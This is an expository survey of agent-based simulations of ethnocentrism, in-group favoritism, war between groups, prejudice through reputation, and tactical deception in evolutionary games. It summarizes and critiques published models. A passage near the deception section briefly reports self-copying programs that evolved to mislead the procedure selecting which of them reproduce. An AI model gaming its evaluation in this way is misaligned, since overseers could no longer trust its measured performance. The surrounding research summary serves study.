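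Suppose this selfish blue region meets a red ethnocentric region along a straight border, with every cell full. When one agent at the border dies, four agents can fill its cell, one from across the border and three from the dead agent's own side.

If the dead agent was blue, the red agent across the border has three red neighbors and an 18% chance. The three blue candidates have 12% each, because nobody helps them. Red's share of the total is 18 out of 54, so when the cell is filled, red takes it about a third of the time. If the dead agent was red, the blue candidate has 12%, and the three red candidates have 16%, 16% and 18%. Blue then takes the cell about 19% of the time. The red region gains more cells than it loses, so the border moves into blue territory.

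The same calculation works for other pairs of strategies. It treats each candidate's share as proportional to its chance of reproducing and ignores crooked borders and multiple deaths, so the figures are approximate.

| Region | Region across the border | Takes / loses, help costs 1 point | Takes / loses, help costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Selfish | 33% / 19% | 29% / 22% |
| Humanitarian | Selfish | 30% / 20% | 26% / 24% |
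| Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | 27% / 24% | 28% / 23% |

"Takes" is the share of the other side's vacant cells that the region fills, and "loses" is the share of the region's vacant cells that the other side fills.

At the normal cost, humanitarians push back a selfish region almost as well as ethnocentric agents do. At the doubled cost they barely advance, because their border agents lose 2 points helping neighbors who give nothing back. If agents cannot tell colors apart, every helper is in this position, which would explain much of the drop from 56% to 14%. An ethnocentric region also expands into a humanitarian one, but more slowly than into a selfish one.

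### Why ethnocentric agents overtake humanitarian ones

The ethnocentric strategy might win because ethnocentric agents are better at suppressing free riders of other colors, or because they benefit directly from humanitarians, who help them across the border and get nothing in return. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009) tested both explanations in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*

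In 50 simulated worlds, humanitarians kept pace with ethnocentric agents for about 300 cycles, then began to decline at about the time the population leveled off at just under 1,600 agents. Both explanations predict this timing. In a sparsely filled world, agents mostly meet their own offspring and siblings, whom humanitarian and ethnocentric agents treat identically. The difference between the two strategies matters only once patches of different colors meet.

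After cycle 300, the numbers of ethnocentric and humanitarian agents had a correlation of −0.992. The correlation hardly changed when Shultz and colleagues controlled for the number of selfish agents, and it was still −0.764 when they controlled for traitors. They took this as support for direct exploitation, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the total population was nearly constant by then and the two strategies made up about 90% of it. One could hardly grow without the other shrinking, whatever the cause.

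Removing strategies from the model is a better test. In these runs, the program replaced any immigrant that had a forbidden strategy and ignored any mutation that would have produced one. The table shows average numbers of agents over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles, from repeat runs of this design in ten worlds.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | Selfish | Traitorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
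| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All but humanitarian | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
| All but ethnocentric | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |
| Ethnocentric only | 1,615 | – | – | – |
| Humanitarian only | – | 1,707 | – | – |

Without ethnocentric agents, humanitarians dominate the free riders and are almost as numerous as ethnocentric agents are without humanitarians. In the fourth row, ethnocentric agents outnumber humanitarians by more than five to one in a world with no free riders, so better control of free riders cannot explain that lead.

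Shultz and colleagues also tested ethnocentric and humanitarian agents separately against selfish agents and found the two strategies equally effective. This comparison probably favors humanitarians. One mutation can turn an ethnocentric agent selfish, but a humanitarian needs two because it differs from a selfish agent in both of its rules. Fewer free riders would therefore have been born among humanitarians. The three-strategy runs largely avoid this problem, since one mutation can turn a humanitarian into a traitor, which refuses to help its own color.

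The last two rows of the table show that a world of humanitarians holds about 6% more agents than a world of ethnocentric agents. Everyone would do slightly better if all were humanitarian, but a humanitarian population cannot keep ethnocentric agents out.

All 50 worlds ended up ethnocentric, but Shultz and colleagues report that about half of them first went through a long period in which humanitarians dominated. This early lead seems to depend on luck. When the first 20 immigrants are all humanitarian, humanitarians get a large head start, while 20 humanitarian immigrants from cycle 101 onward make almost no difference. In both cases, ethnocentric agents take over by about cycle 300. Someone who stopped the simulation at cycle 200 and kept the most common strategy would often have picked the humanitarian one, with no sign that it was about to lose.

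### Whether tags or nearby offspring create the cooperation

Visible tags and offspring that stay close to their parents could each lead to cooperation in the model. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, removed each feature separately and then both together. To stop offspring from staying close, they let a parent try up to four random cells anywhere on the grid, and the parent had no offspring if all four were occupied. They ran each version 30 times for 1,000 cycles at each of six values for the benefit of helping.

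| | Offspring next to parent | Offspring in random cells |
|---|---|---|
| **Four tags** | Cooperation rises and lasts | Cooperation does not emerge |
| **No tags** | Cooperation rises to about the same peak, then declines unless help is cheap | Cooperation does not emerge |

When offspring are placed at random, free riders win, as in any randomly mixing population, and tags alone cannot prevent this. If they instead stay close to their parents, helpers live among other helpers. According to Kaznatcheev and Shultz, if receiving help raises an agent's chance of reproducing by k times as much as giving help lowers it, helping benefits an agent's line as long as at least one in k of the agents it helps belongs to that line. This is a version of Hamilton's rule in which the share of help that reaches the agent's own line replaces relatedness.

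Tags start to matter once the grid is full and patches of agents meet. An agent without tags cannot tell a helper from a free rider. Four tags and four strategies make 16 kinds of agent, so an agent that sees a different tag knows its neighbor is one of the 12 kinds that cannot be its own. It avoids much exploitation by refusing to help any of them.

Tags increase cooperation more when the cost of helping is high relative to the benefit. When the benefit was twice the cost, cooperation was more than 40 percentage points higher with tags than without them. When it was four times the cost, the difference was less than 10 points. Consistent with this pattern, Hammond and Axelrod found a 42-point difference when they doubled the cost, which made the benefit only one and a half times the cost.

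Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from the model. This is plausible with the original payoffs. On a grid with local offspring and no tags, about 80% of agents end up as cooperators, whereas with tags 74% of interactions are cooperative, because ethnocentric agents never help agents of other colors. Tags therefore protect helpers from free riders of other colors, but they also prevent mutually beneficial help between colors. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much helpers give up, so the model does not support a general claim that ethnocentrism either sustains or reduces cooperation.

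The runs without tags also led Kaznatcheev and Shultz to revise the account of how humanitarians lose, because cooperation declined in those runs even though they contained no ethnocentric agents. They concluded that ethnocentric agents mainly exploit humanitarians rather than suppress them, which keeps the ethnocentric population up when conditions get harder for everybody. The payoffs are consistent with this, since the ethnocentric agent gains 3 points and the humanitarian loses 1 when the two meet across a group border.

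They did not expect a small variation of the model to favor humanitarians, because living near one's offspring helps humanitarian and ethnocentric agents equally. Penalizing agents for the ability to tell colors apart does weaken ethnocentrism. They report that in earlier work by Kaznatcheev, the ethnocentric strategy was not robust to increases in this penalty.

### Tags as a guide to ancestry

If cooperation depends on living among relatives, "ethnocentric" agents may simply be using tags to recognize kin, meaning agents descended from the same immigrant. On the standard grid, about three quarters of all interactions are between kin. About 89% of same-color neighbors are kin, and 95% of neighbors that are kin have the same color. An ethnocentric agent that refuses to help other colors therefore avoids helping most unrelated neighbors and turns away only about one relative in twenty. Because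 agents reproduce by copying, many of these relatives are practically clones.

This makes the original result look like kin selection with color as a rough test of ancestry. As that explanation predicts, agents with a better test do even better. When the model includes a strategy that recognizes kin directly, that strategy takes over 76% of the population and ethnocentric agents fall to 16%. Color becomes a poor guide to ancestry when offspring change color often, and humanitarians overtake ethnocentric agents once the tag's mutation rate reaches about 30%. Large neighborhoods also weaken the link. With 16 neighbors instead of four, ethnocentric agents are no more common than selfish ones.

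It also means that most agents in the model do not face much of a dilemma. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent always scores higher by refusing than by helping, but on this grid helpers have so many helpful neighbors that they outscore refusers.

This is a serious objection for human ethnocentrism, because people favor strangers who share their language or religion but are not their clones. Biologists call help among unrelated carriers of the same gene the green-beard effect. The gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with that mark. Impostors who have the mark but do not help can exploit this, and a convincing model would have to show how the help survives them. Hammond and Axelrod's model avoids the problem because its agents live next to their relatives from the start.

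Hammond and Axelrod could answer that they never denied the role of kinship, since they had presented an earlier version of the model as a case of kin selection with unreliable tags. The objection also carries less weight for artificial populations. A program that fills each generation with copies of successful agents routinely produces near-clones, and any visible inherited feature can come to serve as a sign of shared ancestry. But the evolved rule refers only to color, so an agent that has inherited it will help an unrelated agent of the right color and refuse to help its own sibling if the sibling has mutated to another color.

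### Agents that move and remember individuals

Agents in the original model can only judge by color, because they cannot remember whom they have met. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) added this memory in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*. After replicating the original result, they gave each agent an inherited trait that determines whether it responds to a neighbor's group or to the individual neighbor. Agents of either type can always help, always refuse, do what their partner did last time (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite. A group-based agent that plays tit-for-tat responds to its last encounter with anyone of its partner's color.

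De and colleagues also let each agent jump to a random empty cell with probability m in each cycle. They varied m between 0 and 0.08 and averaged 100 runs of 30,000 cycles for each value.

Without movement, 75% of agents were group-based, and most of these helped their own color and refused all others. When m was above 0.02, about 80% were individual-based, and about 70% of those played tit-for-tat. If agents live for ten cycles on average, an m of 0.02 means only about one move every five lifetimes.

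This happens because movement breaks up the patches. Agents then meet more neighbors of other colors, and two agents of the same color are less likely to behave alike, so color becomes a poor predictor of a neighbor's behavior, and an agent's own record of that neighbor is a better one.

Movement probably has this effect only because agents can remember one another. Scattering offspring at random also breaks up the patches, but it left no cooperation at all among Kaznatcheev and Shultz's agents, which had no memory. Memory alone was not enough, since agents that never moved could also remember individuals but still mostly judged by color. Even with memory, most agents in De and colleagues' model refused to help anyone when m was above about 0.1. Tit-for-tat needs repeated meetings with the same partner, and these presumably become too rare.

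De and colleagues add survey data from the 50 U.S. states. In states where more residents were born elsewhere, people agreed less often that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65) and showed more interest in other cultures (0.61). States with many newcomers also differ from others in wealth, age and much else, so these correlations add little to the simulation.

### Groups that agents can join

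People can change their clothes or opinions more easily than their ethnicity. Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism*, built a model around this difference. Each of their 1,000 agents has one of two permanent ethnic markers and one of 1,000 cultural tags, which it can change. Each agent also has a rule that defines its in-group as everyone, those with the same ethnic marker, those with the same cultural tag, or those who match on both.

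In each cycle of this model, which has no grid, every agent picks a partner from its own in-group (or a random agent if its in-group is empty) and may give up 0.1 so that the partner gains 0.2. It then compares its total with that of a random agent from the whole population. If the other agent's total is higher, it copies all of that agent's traits except the ethnic marker. Traits also change at random with a probability of 0.1% per cycle, or 1% for the cultural tag.

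Groups in this model form and collapse repeatedly. A group starts when an agent switches to an unused cultural tag and another copies it. The two help each other, score well and attract more imitators. Eventually one member stops giving but still receives, so it scores higher than the rest, and others copy it until nobody in the group gives. The remaining members leave by copying agents in groups that still cooperate. Cooperation lasts because new groups form faster than free riders ruin old ones. This requires the cultural tag to change more often than the other traits.

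In 20 runs of 3,000 cycles, agents donated in about 92% of their interactions. Around 80% of agents defined their in-group by cultural tag alone, and almost all the rest required a match on both tag and ethnicity. Of all donations, 40% crossed ethnic lines, compared with the 50% expected if all agents had ignored ethnicity.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In some, the stricter definition spread through most of the population, and help between ethnicities collapsed for long periods. Such episodes seem to start by chance. Two founders who help only agents of their own ethnicity can help each other only if they happen to share one. Almost 70% of the strict groups that grew to ten members had two founders of the same ethnicity, compared with the 50% expected from random mixing. Once a strict group is large, it produces many of the new groups, because some of its members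 keep switching to unused tags while retaining their definition of the in-group.

Changeable markers thus weakened ethnic discrimination, but favoritism survived. About 87% of agents still had the strategy of giving to insiders and refusing outsiders, but they divided insiders from outsiders differently.

Cooperation in the model depends largely on two of its assumptions. The first is that agents look for partners inside their own group, which builds in the positive assortment that arises on the grid because offspring are placed near their parents. The second is that agents copy all of a successful agent's traits. Hales and Edmonds call this assumption critical, because agents that could copy only the beneficial traits would be unlikely to cooperate. Such an agent would join a generous group without copying its generosity.

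### A game in which mutual refusal is the worst outcome

*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) keeps the original four strategies but replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Snowdrift game. The game is named for two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck.

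Suppose an agent gains 10 points for getting home and loses 4 for clearing the road. Two cooperators share the work and get 8 each. If only one cooperates, it gets 6 and the other gets 10. If neither cooperates, both get nothing, which is what happens when two ethnocentric agents of different colors meet. A humanitarian that meets an ethnocentric agent of another color is exploited but still gets 6.

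Zhang and colleagues also had agents imitate more successful opponents instead of reproducing, and they made some cells permanently uninhabitable. They varied the number of tags, the cost of cooperating and how tightly the empty cells clustered. With many tags, a low cost and little or moderate clustering, humanitarians dominated and ethnocentric cooperation declined sharply, whatever the starting populations tested. This is probably because more tags mean more encounters between outsiders, so ethnocentric agents end up in mutual defection more often.

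This model differs from Hammond and Axelrod's in several ways, so it does not contradict their result for the original conditions. The choice of game may not be the decisive change, because Kaznatcheev and Shultz report that ethnocentrism evolved in a variety of games on the original grid, including some in which an agent has no rational reason to defect against outsiders.

### Refusing help and doing harm

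Defecting in Hammond and Axelrod's model means withholding help, so an agent's chance of reproducing falls below 12% only if it gives help that nobody returns. A humanitarian with four selfish neighbors loses 4 percentage points by helping them. That leaves it at 8%, below the death rate of 10%, so its line will tend to die out even though nobody has attacked it. An ethnocentric agent with four neighbors of other colors stays at 12%.

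Refusal still affects outsiders, because the regions compete for the same cells. But it saves the refuser a point, so it is selfish in Hamilton's classification. Spite evolved in small populations in the Prisoner's Delight, where an agent lost something by withholding a benefit. The closest parallel in the grid simulations is ethnocentrism in games where defecting against outsiders is not the rational choice.

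De and colleagues describe agents that refuse to cooperate with other colors as "out-group hostile" and connect the effect of mobility with the historical decline in violent conflict. But these agents only defect against outsiders, as selfish agents do against everyone, which limits what the model can contribute to debates about violence. Testing whether selection favors attacks on outsiders requires a model in which agents can lower an outsider's score.

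## Simulations in which groups fight each other

Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents only refuse to help outsiders, but the agents in Choi and Bowles's *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) can kill outsiders and take their places. Choi and Bowles wanted to explain how early humans could have become both generous to their own group and hostile to others, when each trait seems to lower an individual's success. They call hostility toward other groups "parochial altruism" when it harms the individual but benefits its group. In their simulations, neither generosity nor hostility succeeded alone, but the two could spread together because groups that combined them won wars.

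### Four types of agent

The simulated world has 20 groups of 26 agents, and each agent inherits two traits. An altruistic agent gives up 0.01 to produce a public good worth 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. Its own share is less than 0.001, so it would do better not to contribute. A tolerant agent gains 0.001 from peaceful contact with another group for every tolerant agent in that group. A parochial agent is hostile to other groups and gains nothing from peaceful contact.

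| Type | Contributes to its group | Gains from peaceful contact | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists help to start conflicts but won't risk death for their group.

### How groups meet and fight

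*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles's step-by-step description of the program, gives the rules for meetings between groups. In each generation, every group meets another group. The probability that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the shares of tolerant members in the two groups. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B are tolerant, the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 82%.

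Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid damaging conflicts, so the probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B are fighters, the probability of war is 30%. A wins 65% of these wars and the rest end in a draw, so the weaker group never wins.

Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying, so A loses about two agents and B about one. If A wins, everyone still alive in B also dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, in this case 75%. B loses about 20 of its 26 members in total, and children of randomly chosen parents from A take their places. A difference of 40 percentage points is enough to wipe out the losing group.

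One more fighter in A would face a 14% risk of dying in a war and would raise the chance of victory by only about 2 percentage points. The trade-off is better in B, where one more fighter makes war less likely and defeat less deadly. But Choi and Bowles report that, for most mixtures of types, an agent that switched to parochial altruism would lose more fitness than the 0.01 it contributes to the public good.

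After any wars, the agents play the public goods game and reproduce within their groups. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents. The traits mutate at a rate of 0.5%, and a quarter of each new generation moves to randomly chosen groups.

Two of the assumptions make the result harder to obtain. A child inherits each trait separately from either parent, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. Groups also always have 26 members, so a generous group can't outgrow a selfish one and can only expand by conquest.

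### Peace and war as stable outcomes

These rules explain why neither trait does well alone. Tolerant altruists contribute to a public good that mostly benefits others, and their group gets no extra offspring. Parochial non-altruists miss out on up to 0.026 from each peaceful meeting and win nothing, because they don't fight. When both traits are common, a group has many fighters and can take places from groups that have fewer.

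The program starts with only tolerant non-altruists and runs for 50,000 generations. Choi and Bowles also ran ten simulations of 5,000 generations from each of 100 different starting mixtures to see where selection led. The population spent most of its time near one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agents | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial agents | about 15% | about 85% |
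| Agents with both traits | 4% | about two thirds |

With each trait present in 85% of agents, 72% would have both if the traits were independent, which is close to the share in the warlike state. Selection therefore seems to have made both traits common without making agents with one trait more likely to have the other.

In the peaceful state, groups gain from contact and wars are rare, so competition within groups removes altruists and parochials. In the warlike state, frequent conflicts favor groups with many fighters. War is most common when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population, because groups then differ most in strength. Above 70%, most groups are evenly matched and fight less often.

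The population rarely switches between the two states, but a switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years for humans. A switch happens when chance events in mating, migration, mutation and group encounters bring the population to a mixture from which selection leads to the other state.

Fighters benefit each other because evenly matched groups avoid war. Most fighters who go to war therefore face a group with fewer fighters than their own, and the places they win go mostly to the children of groups with many fighters. This is assortment, even though agents do not choose their companions and they mate and migrate at random.

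### War deaths, migration and conquest

How often groups fight is a result of the simulation, but Choi and Bowles chose how deadly the wars are. They set a 14% death rate for fighters and a multiplier of 2.5 for the losing side. When they made defeat less deadly, there were fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths.

Choi and Bowles reply that the model does not depend on implausibly bloody wars. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation, less than a third of the estimate they take from Bowles (2006), *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*. That estimate draws on ethnographic and archaeological evidence, but it is Bowles's own, and the comparison shows only that the mechanism could have worked. Choi and Bowles also stress that there is no evidence for the genes their model assumes.

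An older objection to explanations based on group selection is that migration makes groups more alike, which leaves less for selection between them to act on. For groups of 26 without war, a standard formula gives a relatedness of about 0.05 when a quarter of the agents migrate. Weighted by relatedness, a contribution worth 0.02 has a benefit of 0.001, far below the 0.009 that the contributor loses after receiving its own share. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that the public good alone could not sustain altruism here.

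Choi and Bowles based their 25% migration rate on the movements of hunter-gatherers, so parochial altruism survives a realistic amount of migration in their model. But higher migration or larger groups reduce the number of fighters and war deaths. In *Leaders of war*, where each group follows a single leader into conflicts over natural resources, groups also competed more when they were small, exchanged few migrants and met often.

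*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) argues that the migration objection is strong largely because most models use simple games. If agents play a public goods game repeatedly and decide whether to cooperate based on earlier rounds, altruism can spread despite substantial migration. This weakens the general objection but does not answer it for Choi and Bowles's public goods game, which has only one round.

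Geography may be a bigger problem. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, point out that groups may compete mostly with their neighbors. If cooperative groups have cooperative neighbors, they lose much of their advantage. Choi and Bowles match groups at random, so a successful group keeps meeting weaker ones. If groups fought only their neighbors, a conquering group would soon be surrounded by its own descendants. These groups would have about as many fighters as it does, and under the model's rules, evenly matched groups rarely go to war.

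The model also depends on winners replacing the people they kill. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* includes a version in which the winners kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors. This change favored parochial altruism even more, because each of these children had a fighter from the winning group as one parent.

Groups can also profit from attacking others without conquering them. In *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favours polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2022), groups raid each other for resources, and aggression can evolve without whole groups being exterminated. Willingness to raid, bravery in attack, bravery in defense and helping within the group all evolve together, often producing a mixed population in which some agents are more belligerent or braver than others.

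### Competition between groups without war

Choi and Bowles showed that war can sustain generosity within groups. But they kept group sizes fixed, which ruled out the main peaceful alternative, so they did not show that generosity needs war.

Multilevel selection is selection that acts on individuals and groups at the same time. García and van den Bergh (2011) used it to study parochial altruism, but multilevel selection can also favor cooperation when groups never attack each other. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006), agents play a game with other members of their group, and their offspring stay in that group. A group that reaches a certain size can split in two. Members of cooperative groups reproduce faster, so these groups split more often and can spread without fighting.

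The robot colonies described earlier also competed peacefully, because no robot could interfere with another colony's food. The threshold for spite gives a rough idea of when interfering would have benefited a colony. Among 100 colonies competing for the same places in proportion to their scores, a colony that gave up 1 point would have to destroy more than 99 of the other colonies' points. If only two groups compete for a set of places, as in one of Choi and Bowles's wars, destroying more than 1 point is enough.

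Group-level selection therefore favors kindness within the group whenever kindness improves the group's standing. It favors aggression only if groups can harm each other and the attacking group gains enough from the damage. Aggression evolves much more easily when groups compete in pairs than when many groups compete at once.

Aggression does not require selection between groups either. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, individuals go to war when this maximizes their own fitness, without considering what happens to the group. The model fits broad patterns in ethnography and archaeology. Models with and without group selection can both produce war, so we cannot tell which process made a population warlike just from the fact that it fights.

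### Prejudice that evolves through reputation

In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) simulated hostile attitudes in agents that cannot fight. Their 100 agents play a game of indirect reciprocity, in which a donor can help a recipient by giving up 70% as much as the recipient gains. The recipient may never have a chance to return the help, but donating improves the donor's reputation, so others may help the donor later.

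Each agent belongs permanently to one of several subpopulations, usually five. It also has a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which can evolve. Its in-group is the agents that share both its subpopulation and its prejudice level. Before deciding whether to help, an agent compares its own reputation with the recipient's. If the recipient is outside the in-group, the agent first reduces the recipient's reputation by its own prejudice level.

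Suppose a donor with a reputation of 2 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. An unprejudiced donor that helps agents with equal or higher reputations would donate. At a prejudice level of 0.75, the outsider's reputation counts as only 1, so the donor refuses. The donor's group accepts the refusal as justified and does not lower the donor's reputation. Each agent also has a universal reputation, which is calculated without prejudice, and the donor's universal reputation falls.

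As a side effect, the discount makes a prejudiced agent judge outsiders with bad reputations more leniently than an unprejudiced agent would. Reputations range from −5 to 5, and multiplying a negative one by a fraction moves it toward zero.

After 5,000 games, each agent has a 10% chance of copying another agent's traits, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. When all traits could evolve, prejudice emerged within 10,000 generations, although every agent had started without any. Agents also came to interact mostly with members of their own groups and to copy them more often than outsiders. Cooperation spread at the same time, through the rule of helping those with an equal or higher reputation.

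Prejudiced agents did well because they avoided helping outsiders who might never return the favor. Their poor universal reputation hardly mattered, since most of their games were with insiders. Unprejudiced agents risked helping outsiders who gave nothing back, and refusing to help anyone became the favored strategy in their groups.

Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents played within their group and how often they copied from it. Quite different combinations of these two rates produced the same cooperation level of about 0.7.

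| Games within own group | Copying within own group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

Measuring only cooperation would not distinguish these populations. More contact with outsiders reduced prejudice because agents then needed a good universal reputation. Copying from the whole population also reduced it, even when most games stayed within groups. Prejudice was harder to remove once established. In populations that started fully prejudiced, it declined as the number of subpopulations grew, but only when 90% of games were with outsiders.

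This model has no selection between whole groups, so prejudice can evolve without groups competing as units. The model does assume that an agent's own group excuses prejudiced refusals. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) instead links favoritism to the sharing of reputation information within each group. The prejudice in the first model also consists only of withholding help, and there would be less of it if donating cost less relative to the benefit.

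Choi and Bowles give each agent a single attitude toward all outsiders, as do Whitaker and colleagues, who justify this with evidence that people who dislike one out-group tend to dislike others. But *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), which measured altruism and parochialism in groups involved in real conflicts, found that people's parochialism varied from one out-group to another. The evidence is mixed on whether people who are altruistic within their group also tend to be hostile to outsiders, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*. In Choi and Bowles's model, both traits can be common in a population even when an agent's altruism doesn't predict its hostility.

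## Game simulations and digital organisms that deceive

In the models described so far, agents can refuse help, attack or discriminate, but they cannot hide what they have done. An agent that could hide its cheating might receive help meant for cooperators. Agents can also gain by misleading the procedure that decides which of them reproduce, and self-copying programs evolved to do this in at least one reported case.

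### Cheats that pass as cooperators

Many cooperative agents help only those who help others, so they need to recognize cheats. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) studied what happens when cheats can hide their cheating, for example by lying about their past or by waiting until nobody is watching.

The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in an infinitely large, randomly mixing population. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Conditional cooperators help each other and try to refuse everyone else. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it, but conditional cooperators help them by mistake in a proportion s of meetings. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they try to conceal this, which lowers their payoff by d and works with probability q. When concealment fails, a conditional cooperator may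 still help a deceiver by mistake, so deceivers receive help in a proportion q + s − qs of their meetings with conditional cooperators.

In McNally and Jackson's examples, b is 1.5, c is 0.5 and s is 0.2. A conditional cooperator surrounded by its own type earns 1 per round. An honest defector in the same population earns 0.3, so it cannot spread. If concealment works 80% of the time, a deceiver receives help in 84% of its meetings and earns 1.26 minus the cost of deceiving, so it spreads if d is below 0.26. If concealment works only half the time, the deceiver earns at most 0.9 and cannot spread even if deceiving is free. In general, deceivers can invade when

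b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

But once the deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive, and each still loses d. Honest defectors don't lose d, so they take over. Someone who looked only at the final population would find honest defectors and no trace of the deceivers that ended cooperation.

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, found that a very small group of deceivers can push a much larger population toward always defecting, even if the deceivers invade only temporarily. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied games where agents rely on reputations. They found that deceptive strategies make the reputations incoherent, and cooperation then collapses.

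For deceivers to persist in McNally and Jackson's model, deception must work less well as it becomes more common. They suggest this would happen because cooperators would get better at spotting deception with experience. In the simplest version, q equals the share of the population that does not deceive, so a lone deceiver always succeeds and deception almost always fails when nearly everyone tries it. Solving their equations for the payoffs above gives the following stable mixtures.

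| Cost of deceiving (d) | Conditional cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 |

Without deceivers, everyone would receive a payoff of 1. If less than about 0.05 is deducted from a deceiver's payoff for deceiving, no stable mixture exists, and the population again ends up as honest defectors. Whether deception persists and how common it becomes therefore depend on assumptions about the size of this deduction and how easily others detect deception. The model makes no deduction for cooperators' improved detection. If it did, deceivers would presumably do better.

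Payoffs matter in a similar way in Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*. When a lie would benefit both sides, almost any mixture of liars, truth-tellers, believers and non-believers can evolve, depending on the payoffs.

### Deception among primates

McNally and Jackson also tested whether real primate species that cooperate in more ways deceive more often, as they should if each form of cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Their records of deception came mainly from a survey of primate researchers, and they added later reports from the literature.

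More cooperative species had more reported deception, after adjustments for evolutionary relationships, relative neocortex size, and the number of papers published on each species. For free-ranging animals, one extra point of cooperativeness raised the logarithm of the deception measure by 0.96, with a standard error of 0.34. With captive animals included, the increase was 0.72. Neocortex size had no significant effect in either analysis.

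Almost all the records are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the result initial support for their hypothesis. Observers have more chances to see deception among animals that often share food or form coalitions, and adjusting for the number of published papers only partly corrects for this. The comparison also cannot show whether cooperation or deception came first.

### Policing a shared pool of knowledge

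The conditional cooperators above protect themselves only by refusing to help. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) let agents investigate and punish one another. In their model, knowledge is a public good. An agent contributes by sharing true information, which lowers its payoff by 1, and the participants divide three times the total contributed. Deceivers only pretend to contribute.

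Each population has 100 agents, five of which play in any one game. Agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch at random. Besides cooperators and deceivers, there are open defectors and loners, who stay out of the game and receive a fixed payoff of 0.3. Peer-punishers give up some of their payoff for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers contribute 0.7 to a common system whether or not there is anyone to punish. Interrogators look for deceivers and punish those they catch. A tax on cooperators supports the punishers and interrogators.

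The cost of deceiving has two parts:

cognitive load = agents to deceive × share of open defectors × (1 − skill)

leakage = number of interrogators × (1 − skill) × 0.8

The share of open defectors appears in the first formula because agents are less trusting when defection is common. Skill is how well deceivers communicate, and is set at 0.5 in the main runs. The total is then multiplied by 4/99 because each player meets four of the 99 other agents.

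These formulas explain how deceivers break up a population of peer-punishers. When everyone is a peer-punisher, each contributes 1 and gets back 3, for a net gain of about 2 per game. An open defector would contribute nothing and receive 3, but lose about 2.8 to punishment, leaving it with 0.2. A deceiver also contributes nothing, but nobody punishes it, and its cognitive load is zero when there are no open defectors, so it keeps the full 3. Deceivers therefore spread and replace the peer-punishers, and as punishment becomes rarer, open defection becomes advantageous again.

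Sarkadi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 games for each combination of strategies, and every simulation started with only defectors. The table shows the average shares of agents that did and did not contribute. Loners make up the rest.

| Available policing | Deceivers possible | Contributors / free riders, weaker imitation | Contributors / free riders, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
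| Peer- and pool-punishers | No | 99% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Peer- and pool-punishers | Yes | 19% / 62% | 20% / 62% |
| Pool-punishers and interrogators | Yes | 19% / 59% | 19% / 59% |
| Peer-punishers and interrogators | Yes | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% |
| Agents that interrogate and pool-punish | Yes | 14% / 60% | 13% / 60% |
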